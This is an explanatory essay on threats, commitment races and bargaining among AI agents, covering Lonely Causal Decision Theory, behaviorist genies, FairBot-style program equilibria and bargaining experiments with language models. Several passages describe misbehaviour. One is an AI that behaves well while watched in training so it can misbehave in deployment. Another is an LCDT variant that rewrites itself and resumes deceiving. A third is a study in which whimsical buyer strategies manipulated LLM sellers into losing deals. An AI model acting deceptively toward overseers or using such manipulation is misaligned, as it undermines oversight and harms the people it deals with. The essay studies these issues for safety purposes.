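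Costly fights and submission to threats are also fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo doubts that we can expect the same of AIs. An AI may be able to make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, and to prove to others that it has done so. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any person, and they may care less about their reputations. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

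Another hope is that advanced agents will converge on a shared norm, such as making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni grants that fair demands are less risky, because more agents will accept them, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for fairness. But the norm would solve the problem only if nearly all powerful agents adopted it, or if an agent following it could be confident that the other side would adapt. That confidence is hard to justify, since the agent itself refuses to adapt.

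The first condition needs more than a shared decision theory. Two agents might follow the same theory but model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other. They might also have to bargain before they are capable enough to find the best method, and the best method depends on whom they expect to meet. Optimists often compare bargaining to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents can use conditional commitments to reach an outcome they both prefer. DiGiovanni replies that in a bargaining problem each agent prefers a different outcome, and that greater intelligence doesn't obviously resolve this disagreement. Widespread convergence is therefore still mostly an assumption.

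Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each starts by offering the division it considers fair, such as 100 for each side. If the other rejects it, the agent makes further offers that gradually lower both sides' payoffs, its own more than the other's, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two should eventually agree on an outcome that is wasteful but better than fighting, and neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness.

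DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works if both agents take part, but argues that one may refuse. In the example, an aligned AI called Friendly faces a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure. With it, Friendly would have less to fear from conflict and might demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid part of this difficulty, because the agents can benefit from them without agreeing on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use them, but doesn't take this for granted.

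Targets that Alice can't tell apart might also cooperate by all committing to refuse. Once she thinks that more than half have committed, she does better to examine a target before threatening it. This assumes that the targets cooperate, but each developer would rather leave the refusing to others, so they would need some way to enforce the agreement. Threateners could also cooperate, for example by sharing lists of agents that have given in.

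Developers can also try to stop AIs from making threats. *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* argues that when someone carries out a threat, both the threatener and the target are in a sense responsible for the outcome. On this view, making AIs less willing or able to threaten others is, at first sight, about as important as changing how potential targets respond. It would also help Bob in a way his own commitments can't, because an Alice with no inclination to make threats doesn't enter the race.

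## Whether an agent can consistently disregard other agents

Agents get drawn into commitment races because they work out how others will react to them. A designer could try to remove this reasoning from an AI, but the AI would still have to choose actions in a world with other agents. Two AI safety proposals are specific enough to check whether it could do so consistently. In one, the AI ignores its influence on other agents. In the other, it doesn't model their minds in any detail.

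### Lonely Causal Decision Theory

The first proposal is Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT), introduced in the online post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). Its proposers wanted to prevent deception, not threats. They doubted that anyone could define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so they looked for a broader restriction that would rule it out along with some harmless behaviour. An AI has no motive to deceive people if it treats their decisions as beyond its influence.

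An LCDT agent starts with a causal model of its situation, a diagram with arrows showing what affects what. The diagram includes the agent's own decision, other agents' decisions, chance events and the agent's payoff. The agent then takes four steps.

1. It finds every path of arrows that leads from its present decision to another decision, including its own later ones.
2. It cuts the last arrow in each of these paths, the one that enters the other decision.
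3. It fills the gap with a fixed prior, meaning a set of probabilities for what it will do itself. From these it works out how likely the other agent is to take each action, and it keeps those odds the same whichever option it is considering.
4. It chooses the action with the best expected results in the altered diagram, as causal decision theory recommends.

Alice's threat makes a small diagram, with two routes from Bob's answer to his money.

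Bob's answer → Alice's button → Bob's money

Bob's answer → Bob's money

The first route exists because Alice presses the button if Bob refuses, and the second because paying costs him $1,000. If Bob uses LCDT, he cuts the arrow from his answer to Alice's button. Suppose his prior probability of paying is 60%. Alice presses only if he refuses, so he puts the chance that she presses at 40%, whether he is considering paying or refusing.

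| | Bob's expected money with the arrow | Bob's expected money after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| He pays | $9,000 | $5,400 |
| He refuses | $0 | $6,000 |

After the cut, Bob sees paying as giving away $1,000 for nothing, so he refuses. The exact prior doesn't matter as long as it assigns some probability to his paying. If it makes refusal certain, he expects Alice to press the button whatever he does, so he is indifferent. The proposers assume in a similar case that an indifferent agent takes the cheapest option, which is to do nothing. For Bob, that means keeping his money.

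LCDT makes Bob refuse this threat even after Alice has made it, without a prior commitment or a logical decision theory. As with any other policy of refusal, he is safe only if Alice knows about his policy before she commits to carrying out the threat.

In the proposers' main test, an AI can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment. Misbehaving earns it 1 point in training, where the overseer then stops it, and 4 points in deployment. An ordinary planner may behave well at first to reach the larger reward. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer, so it sees no benefit in waiting and misbehaves every time. The proposers want this result because developers can then see the problem during training and correct it.

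### Predicting people without influencing them

An LCDT agent still predicts what other agents will do. In one of the proposers' simpler problems, a person takes one action a quarter of the time and another the rest of the time, and the AI scores a point for matching them. The AI has no arrow to cut, so it picks the more common action, as any sensible agent would. The proposers also considered cutting the arrows between all agents, but rejected this because the AI could no longer predict how people affect one another.

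This leaves Alice a way to profit from threatening Bob. Suppose a vending machine sells a $3,000 safe that the button can't reach. Bob thinks there is a 40% chance that Alice will press the button, so he expects to have $6,000 if he only refuses and $7,000 if he also buys the safe, and he buys it. If Alice owns the machine, she gains $2,500 even after spending $500 to press the button. Bob ignores how his answer affects Alice, but he reacts to what he expects her to do, so he isn't strategically absent even in the weak sense.

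*A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) calls a rule for choosing actions *strategic* if it shows at least some concern for the agent's own payoffs and is also *other responsive*, meaning that changing only the other players' payoffs can change what the agent does. If Alice's payoff from pressing the button fell so low that she would never press it, Bob would stop buying the safe, although his own payoffs were the same. By this definition, an LCDT agent reasons strategically.

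Decision rules that reduce each possible outcome to a single number before any further reasoning can provably never be strategic. One such rule is to choose at random among all available actions. An agent can therefore disregard others' incentives without contradiction, but it has to give up more than LCDT does.

### What LCDT costs

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that LCDT makes an AI less capable. An LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't think the request will affect what the person does. If its task is to give someone an answer and it earns a point when they approve, every answer looks equally good to it. A commenter added that an AI whose rewards come directly from a person would be indifferent to those rewards and might as well act at random. It could do much better if a sensor supplied the reward, and it would then have less reason to manipulate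 bystanders.

The theory also requires labels showing which parts of the diagram are agents' decisions, and its guarantees fail if the labels are wrong. The proposal's example is an AI that models a person as a mechanism with many parts, none of which counts as an agent. Such an AI would see no obstacle to deceiving the person, because it would regard the deception as operating a machine.

They propose making up for the lost capability by using LCDT agents as simulators. The AI's only task would be to output what some other system would do, such as an imagined person who can consult simulated copies of themselves. It can do this without influencing anyone, and it has no reason to tamper with the system it imitates. This design would suit an adviser better than an agent that has to trade with people.

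### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's idea of an AI whose designers have stopped it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie could still be very good at understanding material objects and technology, and Yudkowsky thinks that might be enough for some important achievements.

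The restriction has several purposes. An AI with only a crude model of its programmers would find it harder to manipulate them. It would be less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer. It would also find it harder to improve itself, because its own mind is one of those it can't study closely.

An LCDT agent ignores how Alice would react to it, even though it may understand her very well. A behaviorist genie understands her poorly, but its definition doesn't stop it from reacting to her. Without modeling Alice's beliefs or desires, it could learn that people who threaten to press a button usually do it unless someone pays, and then pay her. To be unresponsive, it would also have to ignore simple regularities in how people behave.

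The restriction is hard to enforce too. Arbital lists what a designer might need, including a reliable way to detect when the AI is trying to model a human. This has to cover attempts to model things that humans only partly affect, including most prices, roads and buildings. The restriction must also survive any changes the AI makes to itself. A critic commenting on the page said it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for safety. The critic also doubted the benefit, arguing that an AI that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people probably already has something deeply wrong with it.

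### Not thinking about distant superintelligences

In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky recommends that every AI except a fully autonomous one avoid thinking about vastly more intelligent minds elsewhere in the universe. He worries that such a mind could manipulate an AI's beliefs about its surroundings without ever communicating with it.

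The distant mind would simulate many copies of the AI, each with the same experiences as the original. If the AI thinks there are 999 simulated copies and that it is equally likely to be any of the thousand, it gives itself a one in a thousand chance of being the original. The most probable explanation of what it sees is then that it is in a simulation, where the distant mind decides what is true. If the AI's goal is to do what its programmers really want, the distant mind could choose what the "programmers" behind the simulated keystrokes want.

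Yudkowsky expects that distant superintelligences could, by default, use simulations to influence an AI that meets three conditions. The AI must reason about what causes its sensory input. It must expect distant superintelligences to follow a logical decision theory and to care about what happens in our part of the universe. And its goals must depend on its beliefs about its environment, so that changing those beliefs changes what it does. A superintelligence might find the simulations worthwhile because they would take few resources compared with what it would gain from control over the AI's future. It would be even better off if merely expecting the simulations were enough to influence the AI, because then it would never have to run them.

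All the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the other mind. An AI that never forms this model is safe for the same reason as Schelling's gunman who doesn't understand his victims' language. LCDT might not give the same protection. One commenter imagined a hostile agent that simulates 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and uses a simple program to reward a particular action. Because the program isn't an agent, the AI wouldn't cut the causal link between its action and the program.

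The scenario is very speculative, but the advice is easier to follow than the behaviorist genie's restriction. Nobody has seen aliens, so an AI can ignore them without distorting its other beliefs much. It would still need a way to recognise the forbidden topic. Yudkowsky also suggests alarms that go off if the AI starts to imagine such minds, and checks that rely on a direct signal to the AI rather than on its beliefs about where the signal came from.

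### Where agents end and the rest of the world begins

All these designs require separating agents from everything else. There may be no principled way to do so, since a person is both an agent and a collection of cells, and a company is made of people, documents and software. If the distinction is arbitrary, the choice of what the AI disregards is too.

The best reply is a test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which roughly counts a system as an agent if it would switch to a different policy when its actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse starts going left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

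Researchers can apply the test by experiment, and Kenton and colleagues show how to work out from the results, under certain assumptions, which parts of a system are decisions. This answers the objection that the distinction is arbitrary. But the result depends on whether the process that created a system counts as part of it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most AI systems trained by trial and error have fixed policies after training, so they are agents only when considered together with their training process.

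Either choice causes problems for Bob. If he looks only at the system itself, Alice can hand her threat to a fixed program that wipes out his money unless he pays. He doesn't label the program as an agent, so he keeps the arrow from his answer to the button and pays. This resembles the fake boulder. If he also considers how the system was designed, he avoids that trap but may have to treat a thermostat as something he can't influence, and so see no point in turning up the heat.

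*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests teaching the AI to label things as people do, because people tend to see agents even where there are none. Labelling too many things as agents would be the safer mistake, though it would make the AI less useful. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which uses similar diagrams to stop AIs from manipulating people, also warns that it is unclear how to divide the world into parts in real settings. The reply to this objection therefore only partly succeeds. A designer can draw a principled line between agents and other things, but others can arrange to fall on whichever side suits them.

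### Treating later decisions as someone else's

An LCDT agent also cuts the arrows to its own later decisions, so it treats its future self as another agent. This seems to rule out planning. One critic gave the example of an AI that deletes itself to free up disk space because it assumes its future self will behave the same way regardless. Another pointed out that even thinking a problem through takes several steps, each useful because of what the AI does next.

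The proposers reply that an LCDT agent can still make long-term plans if its prior makes it likely enough that it will continue them. Suppose Bob can load a van today for $100 and earn $1,000 if he drives it tomorrow. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that he will drive, he expects to make $800 by loading the van, so he loads it. If he thinks the chance is 5%, he expects to lose $50, so he leaves it empty. He also sees no point in writing down the address for himself, because the note would help only by influencing tomorrow's decision, which he assumes he can't do.

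Nobody has settled where this prior should come from. The proposers say it isn't clear how to compute it, though the choice makes no difference in their test problems. Farquhar and colleagues handle later decisions in a related way, by assuming the agent will follow whatever policy it currently expects its future self to follow. That seems more sensible than an arbitrary prior, and it lets the agent plan in the ordinary way as long as its expectations are accurate.

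Cutting off later decisions also has the advantage that an LCDT agent has no reason to remove its own restriction, because it doesn't think that rewriting itself would change what it does later. The proposers considered a version that cuts arrows only after they have passed through one other decision, which would let the agent influence its next decision. That version rewrote itself in most of the problems that allowed it, and it went back to deceiving people. Because an LCDT Bob doesn't think he can influence his later decisions, he would also never bind his future self to a threat or a refusal, so he wouldn't join a commitment race by choice. An agent can therefore consistently treat its later decisions as another agent's, although doing so is a serious handicap.

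### Beliefs that are false by design

An LCDT agent acts as if it can't influence anyone, which is false. One commenter gave an example of the strange predictions this can produce. An AI can burn a person's kite, and its prior assigns a one-third probability each to the person steering the kite left, steering it right and gesturing angrily. Because the AI must assume that its action doesn't change these probabilities, it predicts a two-thirds chance that the person will steer the kite even after the kite has been burned.

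Another commenter replied that the model would still give each action a score rather than break down, but would predict something odd, such as a person going through the motions with a loose string. The score may then be a poor guide to what will happen. The same problem could make the AI accept terrible harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere, if the harm depends on how people react. A defender of the theory replied that the AI would do this openly during training, when its developers could correct it.

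The better reply is that the AI doesn't have to believe anything false. According to the proposers, the cut happens only when the AI makes a decision, so it can keep and improve an accurate model of the world in which it influences people. The altered diagram describes which effects count in the AI's choice. Similarly, a judge can ignore the political consequences of a ruling while still expecting them.

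Farquhar and colleagues put this idea into the agent's objective. In their example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, and the short way earns 10 but has a person standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. Their agent scores each plan as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent notices and takes the short way.

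This answers the charge of inconsistency, since an agent can know about an effect and give it no weight, but it doesn't stop the agent from having the effect. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated system that recommends articles to readers. Their method slowed the drift in readers' tastes but didn't stop it, because readers became more interested in whatever the system showed them. They conclude that the method is safe only if the agent's unintended influence is harmless. An LCDT Bob has a similar problem. Even if he knows that refusing will make Alice press the button, he still loses his $10,000.

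### The designer's strategic choice

Even if Bob never reasons about Alice, somebody may have made him that way because of her. Suppose Carol, who owns and designs Bob, makes him refuse threats because she expects this to discourage people from making them. Her choice depends on what others want and how they will react, so by Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition she is reasoning strategically, and the design has only moved that reasoning from Bob to her.

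The thermostat example supports the objection. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that an analysis meant to detect goals should usually include that process. Bob may not adapt to Alice, but Carol would have built him differently if Alice had been different, so Bob and Carol together form a system that responds to Alice.

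The best reply is that Alice needs someone she can influence now. A bank manager installs a time lock because of robbers, but once it is in place, a robber gains nothing by threatening the clerk. In the same way, Carol's reasons for making Bob refuse don't give Alice a way to influence him. Not every unresponsive machine results from a strategic choice, either. Pocket calculators don't respond to threats because nobody had a reason to build them differently.

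This reply works only if Carol can't change her mind cheaply. Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button, and Carol can rewrite Bob for $2,000 so that he pays. The rewrite and the payment together cost Carol $3,000, while refusing costs her $10,000, so she rewrites him. To remove that incentive, a rewrite would have to cost more than $9,000 or take longer than Alice is willing to wait. AI developers normally want to be able to correct their systems quickly and cheaply. As long as they can, a threatener who can't sway the AI still has a reason to pressure the developer.

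## How much usefulness such an agent gives up

People need to influence Bob in other ways besides correcting him. Most work an AI could do involves other people's requests, prices and offers, so an agent that ignores them all can do little of it. The LCDT agent that can't ask anyone to open a door is an extreme case of this.

Suppose Alice offers Bob $1,000 to paint her house. The job costs him $600 in paint and time and is worth $1,500 to her, so he gains $400 and she gains $500. In a year with ten such offers and one threat of the original kind, Bob ends up $3,000 ahead if he says yes to everything. If he responds to nothing, and Alice knows it, he breaks even. If he accepts the offers and is known to refuse threats, he ends up $4,000 ahead. Ignoring everything is better than agreeing to everything only if agreeing would bring him more than two threats for every five offers. That could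 happen, since always paying attracts threats.

The Bob who earns $4,000 is not strategically absent even in the weak sense, because Alice gains $500 by influencing him with money. The same is true of any agent that trades. A designer who wants a useful agent therefore has to pursue a narrower goal, that others can gain by making the agent offers but not by threatening it.

### What a program that always defects forgoes

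The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code gives a simple measure of the lost usefulness. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Barasz and colleagues call the rock that always defects DefectBot and the rock that always cooperates CooperateBot.

Their program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. As long as those axioms don't prove anything false, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

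A second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. This lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. The table shows what the program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
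| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

DefectBot gets 1 against FairBot, half of the 2 that a second FairBot would get. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, because that would require FairBot to cooperate with a defector. Two FairBots are in equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states, because neither owner would gain by submitting a different program.

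How much a program loses by being unresponsive depends on the other programs it meets. If a share *f* of them are FairBots and the rest are DefectBots, DefectBot averages 1 and FairBot averages 1 + *f*. DefectBot therefore gives up *f* on average, which is zero when all the others are DefectBots.

CooperateBot gets 0 against PrudentBot, just as the rock that always cooperates got 0 against Alice. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could "repay" the virus for not mutating into something worse by going out and infecting friends, but nobody feels obliged to. Others would likewise feel no obligation to repay an AI that helped everyone regardless of how they behaved.

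FairBot also does well against the threat in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, where Alice's program defects if Bob cooperates and nukes if he does anything else. If Bob uses FairBot, it can't find a proof that Alice's program will cooperate, because that program never does, so FairBot defects as DefectBot would. If Alice reads FairBot's code before choosing her own program, she has no reason to make the threat. In this game, a conditional cooperator is as well protected as DefectBot and still benefits from cooperating with programs like itself.

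### Why two FairBots cooperate

A FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other agent will, so it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. They can't work it out by simulating each other, because the simulations would nest forever. Mutual defection seems as consistent with their code as mutual cooperation.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, let *B* be the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and write □*A* for "*A* is provable". The programs' code guarantees that

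□*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.

If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then so are *A* and *B* separately, and both programs cooperate. In symbols,

□(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).

This line is provable in arithmetic because it follows from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, *A* ∧ *B* is then provable too. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. A version that only checks proofs up to a fixed length also works if the limit is high enough.

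Barasz and colleagues say these results don't yet mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and their searches might take impossibly long. An opaque Bob would do no better against FairBot than DefectBot does, because FairBot can't prove anything about code it can't read.

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot, which defects against DefectBot. They don't expect such programs to arise naturally. They see a more practical difficulty in games with several good outcomes, because programs like FairBot offer no way to choose among them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can settle on mutual cooperation, but two traders also have to agree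 on a price.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game deals with disagreements about what split is fair. Mikhail Samin, whose LessWrong post prompted the objection about boulders, presents a version with 12 units to divide. The Responder considers 6 each fair. If the Proposer tries to keep *x* units, where *x* is more than 6, the Responder accepts with a probability slightly below 6/*x*. A Proposer who tries to keep 7 succeeds just under 6/7 of the time, and so gets just under 6 units on average.

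| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder expects (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 11 | 55% | 0.5 |

The Responder sets these chances so that asking for 8 leaves the Proposer slightly worse off than asking for 7. It doesn't punish the Proposer more than that, because an unfair proposal may be an honest mistake.

If the Proposer honestly but mistakenly believes that 7 to 5 is fair, about one deal in seven still fails, and the two players together lose 1.7 units on average. A Responder who accepted everything would avoid this loss but would give Proposers a reason to offer only 1 unit. If the Responder adjusts its idea of fairness whenever deals fail, others may exaggerate their own claims to shift it in their favor. Samin would not adjust when dealing with a very different kind of agent. A critic replied that in complicated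 real bargains, where ideas of fairness may be far apart, this could waste almost as much as never giving in.

The rule also fails if the Proposer can try again. Suppose it first demands 11 units and offers an even split if the Responder refuses. The first demand is worth about 6 units to the Proposer on average, and the second offer adds 6 × 5/11, so it expects about 8.7 in total. Samin suggests that the Responder refuse opening offers, explain the rule, and draw the random number only once, for the final offer. But people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer, such as discovering that their alternative is worse than they thought. A Responder that refuses to reopen negotiations loses those deals. The critic who raised this problem could not find a rule that allowed such second offers without also rewarding a Proposer who opens with 11.

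### Applying the rule to threats

Samin extends the rule to threats with a game of Chicken. If both drivers go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. Samin considers it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

Now suppose the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability *p*, the other driver expects

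5*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

Committing gives the other driver less than 2 on average if *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. Samin's driver swerves 97% of the time, so the other driver gets 1.85 on average and would have done better to accept the coin toss. Samin's driver averages about −4. Never swerving would lose 100 every time, and always swerving would lose only 1 but would give the other driver the full 5 for committing.

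This works only if the two drivers could have arranged the coin toss. If they couldn't, and would otherwise both swerve, the other driver expects 1.85 from committing and 0 from not committing, and so commits. You would then have to swerve less than 95.2% of the time to make the commitment unprofitable. In Alice's case the alternative is keeping her $10,000, and the same calculation gives the one-in-three limit from the original example. Samin recommends that a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs refuse outright.

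An agent that responds selectively can therefore deter threats while giving up much less usefulness than one that never responds. But it has to know what the other side would have got otherwise, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

### The mortgage lender

If Bob accepts offers and refuses threats, he pays whenever he mistakes a threat for an offer. He can therefore tolerate this mistake with at most a third of Alice's $1,000 threats, or 9% if she demands $5,000. Mistaking an offer for a threat costs him $400 for every painting job he turns down. Alice can also choose the wording most likely to mislead Bob, so these limits apply to his error rate on that wording, which may be much higher than his average.

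A mortgage lender might write to a borrower that it will repossess their house unless they pay. The letter looks like Alice's message because it contains a demand and describes a harm that will follow a refusal. A borrower who ignores it on principle will lose the house.

Suppose the lender can raise $180,000 by selling the house. If the borrower doesn't pay, the lender would want to repossess the house even if it had never expected the letter to change his mind. In Schelling's terms, the letter is a warning rather than a threat.

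But suppose the house would now bring in only $5,000, and repossessing it would cost $8,000 in legal fees. The lender would lose $3,000 by following through, and would do so only to keep this borrower or others paying. Taken alone, the letter now fits the definition of a threat. But the lender would not have made the loan if it had known that this borrower would ignore such a letter.

A different test works for both versions. The test is whether the target would have been better off if everyone had known in advance that he would never respond. Bob would have been better off, because Alice would have left him alone, but the borrower would not, because he would never have had the house. The letter is therefore part of a trade, much like paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

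The second test seems better suited to an AI that has to keep agreements, but it is harder to apply. Bob has to work out how people would have treated him if he had been different, which logical decision theorists can't yet calculate in general. He also needs to know other people's motives, which he may have no way to check. For example, a neighbour plays loud music and offers to turn it down for $10. This is a trade if he likes his music loud, but extortion if he turned it up because people pay him to stop. Bob hears the same noise and pays the same price either way, so to tell the two apart he has to know what the neighbour would have played if nobody ever paid.

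Payments can sustain a practice that nobody planned. Suppose photographers sometimes catch adulterous couples in the background of their pictures and charge them to keep the pictures private. No photographer looks for such couples, but only those who happen to work where couples meet earn enough to stay in business. The couples' payments therefore keep the practice going. If Bob decided whether to pay by judging each photographer's intentions, he would pay and help sustain it.

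Philosophers who write about coercion face the same problem. Following Robert Nozick, they call the situation used for comparison the *baseline*. Some define it as what would have happened otherwise, and others as what should have happened. The second definition would be easier to build into an AI, because contracts and laws already state much of what people are entitled to do. For example, a lender may repossess a house under the terms of the loan, but Alice has no right to destroy Bob's money. But people can also apply a lot of pressure legally. A rival who offers to stop selling at a loss if Bob leaves the market may be within the law, but is still making a threat.

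### Extortion without a message

Some extortion involves no stated threat for Bob to classify. In *implicit extortion*, a manipulator uses actions that hurt both sides to get something from the target. The post argues that agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it has received, are especially susceptible to this.

Suppose a rival sells advertisements and spreads rumours about Bob's shop in any week when Bob doesn't buy one. An advertisement costs Bob $300 more than it brings in, and a week of rumours costs him $500. If Bob learns only from weekly profits, he will learn to buy the advertisement, because he does $200 better in the weeks when he buys it. He never receives a demand, so a filter that checks his messages for threats would find nothing.

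To resist this manipulation, Bob would have to ask whether someone is making the rumours depend on his actions in order to profit. But he can't ignore everything that depends on his actions, because honest customers also teach him through rewards. If they buy less when his service is slow, he should learn to work faster.

### How AI agents respond to strange arguments

Experiments on current agents suggest that an agent can recognise familiar pressure and still give in to something unfamiliar. In the Microsoft Research study *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had language models bargain over coffee beans. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each at $8, so both gained at any price in between. They had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. The researchers counted an agent as vulnerable if it accepted a deal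 that left it worse off than walking away.

When GPT-5 played both roles for 1,000 rounds without any special instructions, every deal benefited both sides. The researchers then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to bargaining, to generate about 30,000 strategies for the buyer. In one strategy, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claimed that its wallet had reached a mathematical limit and that it could not pay more than $3 a bean.

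| Seller | Share of negotiations in which it made a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The models mostly resisted standard tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to handle these in training but had no ready response to stranger tactics, so they went along with the story. The experiment didn't directly test this hypothesis.

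The buyer with the limited wallet claims that nothing the seller does can raise its price. The seller doesn't need to know whether this is true, because selling a $4 bean for $3 loses money either way. A separate check that blocked any sale below $4 would have prevented every loss counted in the table.

Such a check would miss a good deal of pressure. The seller gains $2 on a bean sold at $6 but only 50 cents at $4.50, so a buyer who talked it down to the lower price would take three-quarters of its gain without appearing in the results. The figures are also averages over thousands of strategies, so they don't show how often the most effective one would work if a buyer used it repeatedly. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The strategies were mostly tricks and appeals rather than threats with real consequences, so the low rates for two of the models don't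 show that they would resist Alice.

A simpler defence is not to bargain at all. A seller with a fixed price, like an ordinary vending machine, responds to payment and ignores buyers' stories. Suppose buyers' valuations are spread evenly between $4 and $8. A seller who charges $6 sells to half of them and gains $1 per bean on average, counting the beans it doesn't sell. A negotiator who learned each buyer's valuation and split the difference would also gain $1 on average. Buyers would gain an average of $1 from the negotiator but only 50 cents from the fixed price, because half of them would leave with nothing. In this example, the fixed price costs the seller nothing but reduces the total benefit by a quarter. An AI's owner might therefore choose a fixed price even if an agent that bargains would serve the public better.

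### Agents that learn to make commitments

AI agents can also learn a form of conditional cooperation without reading each other's code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents in three-stage games. Each agent first proposes an action for itself. Each then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the environment makes them carry it out. Otherwise, each chooses its own action.

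In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Agents using the commitment method learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect when no joint commitment was in force. Agents trained separately by a standard method, with no way to commit, also ended up defecting.

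Zhu and colleagues infer from the learned policies that their agents would also cope with a partner who always proposes to defect, because the agents would reject the plan and defect too. The agents therefore behave much like FairBot, with the enforced plan replacing the proof. The method also worked in a game where one player could gain only at the other's expense in any single round. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns and averaged 0.5 each per round, compared with zero when they had no agreement. In another game, groups of up to ten agents agreed on joint plans more than 99% of the time.

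These are small games with known rules, in an environment that always enforces agreements. The agents also could not make threats like Alice's, so the experiments don't show whether they would refuse one. But a designer could use the commitment procedure's rule that a plan binds nobody unless everyone accepts it. Under this rule, Alice could not use the procedure to bind herself to press the button against Bob's wishes. She would need some other way to commit, and Bob could keep trading through the procedure while refusing demands made any other way.

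## Whether an agent that never responds can still be targeted

If Bob refuses every demand, Alice gains nothing by making one, but she may still have reasons to harm him that don't depend on his answer. For example, he might be in her way, like a boulder that road builders dynamite to clear a route.

### Reasons to harm an agent that won't react

Alice may be able to take what she wants without Bob's help. If her button transferred his $10,000 to her instead of destroying it, still at a cost of $500, she would gain $9,500 by pressing it and would have no reason to make a demand first. Bob's policy on threats wouldn't matter, and he would need better security to protect his money.

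An agent that never responds may also be targeted because it is in another agent's way. Suppose Bob's van blocks the road to Alice's warehouse, which costs her $800, and she can crush the van for $500. If Bob accepted offers, she could pay him $100 to move it, and both would be better off. If he responds to nothing, her best option is to crush it. An agent that ignores everyone is therefore more exposed to this kind of harm than one that trades.

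Alice might also misjudge Bob, or commit herself before she finds out what he is like. Bob then loses the full $10,000, even though Alice gains nothing.

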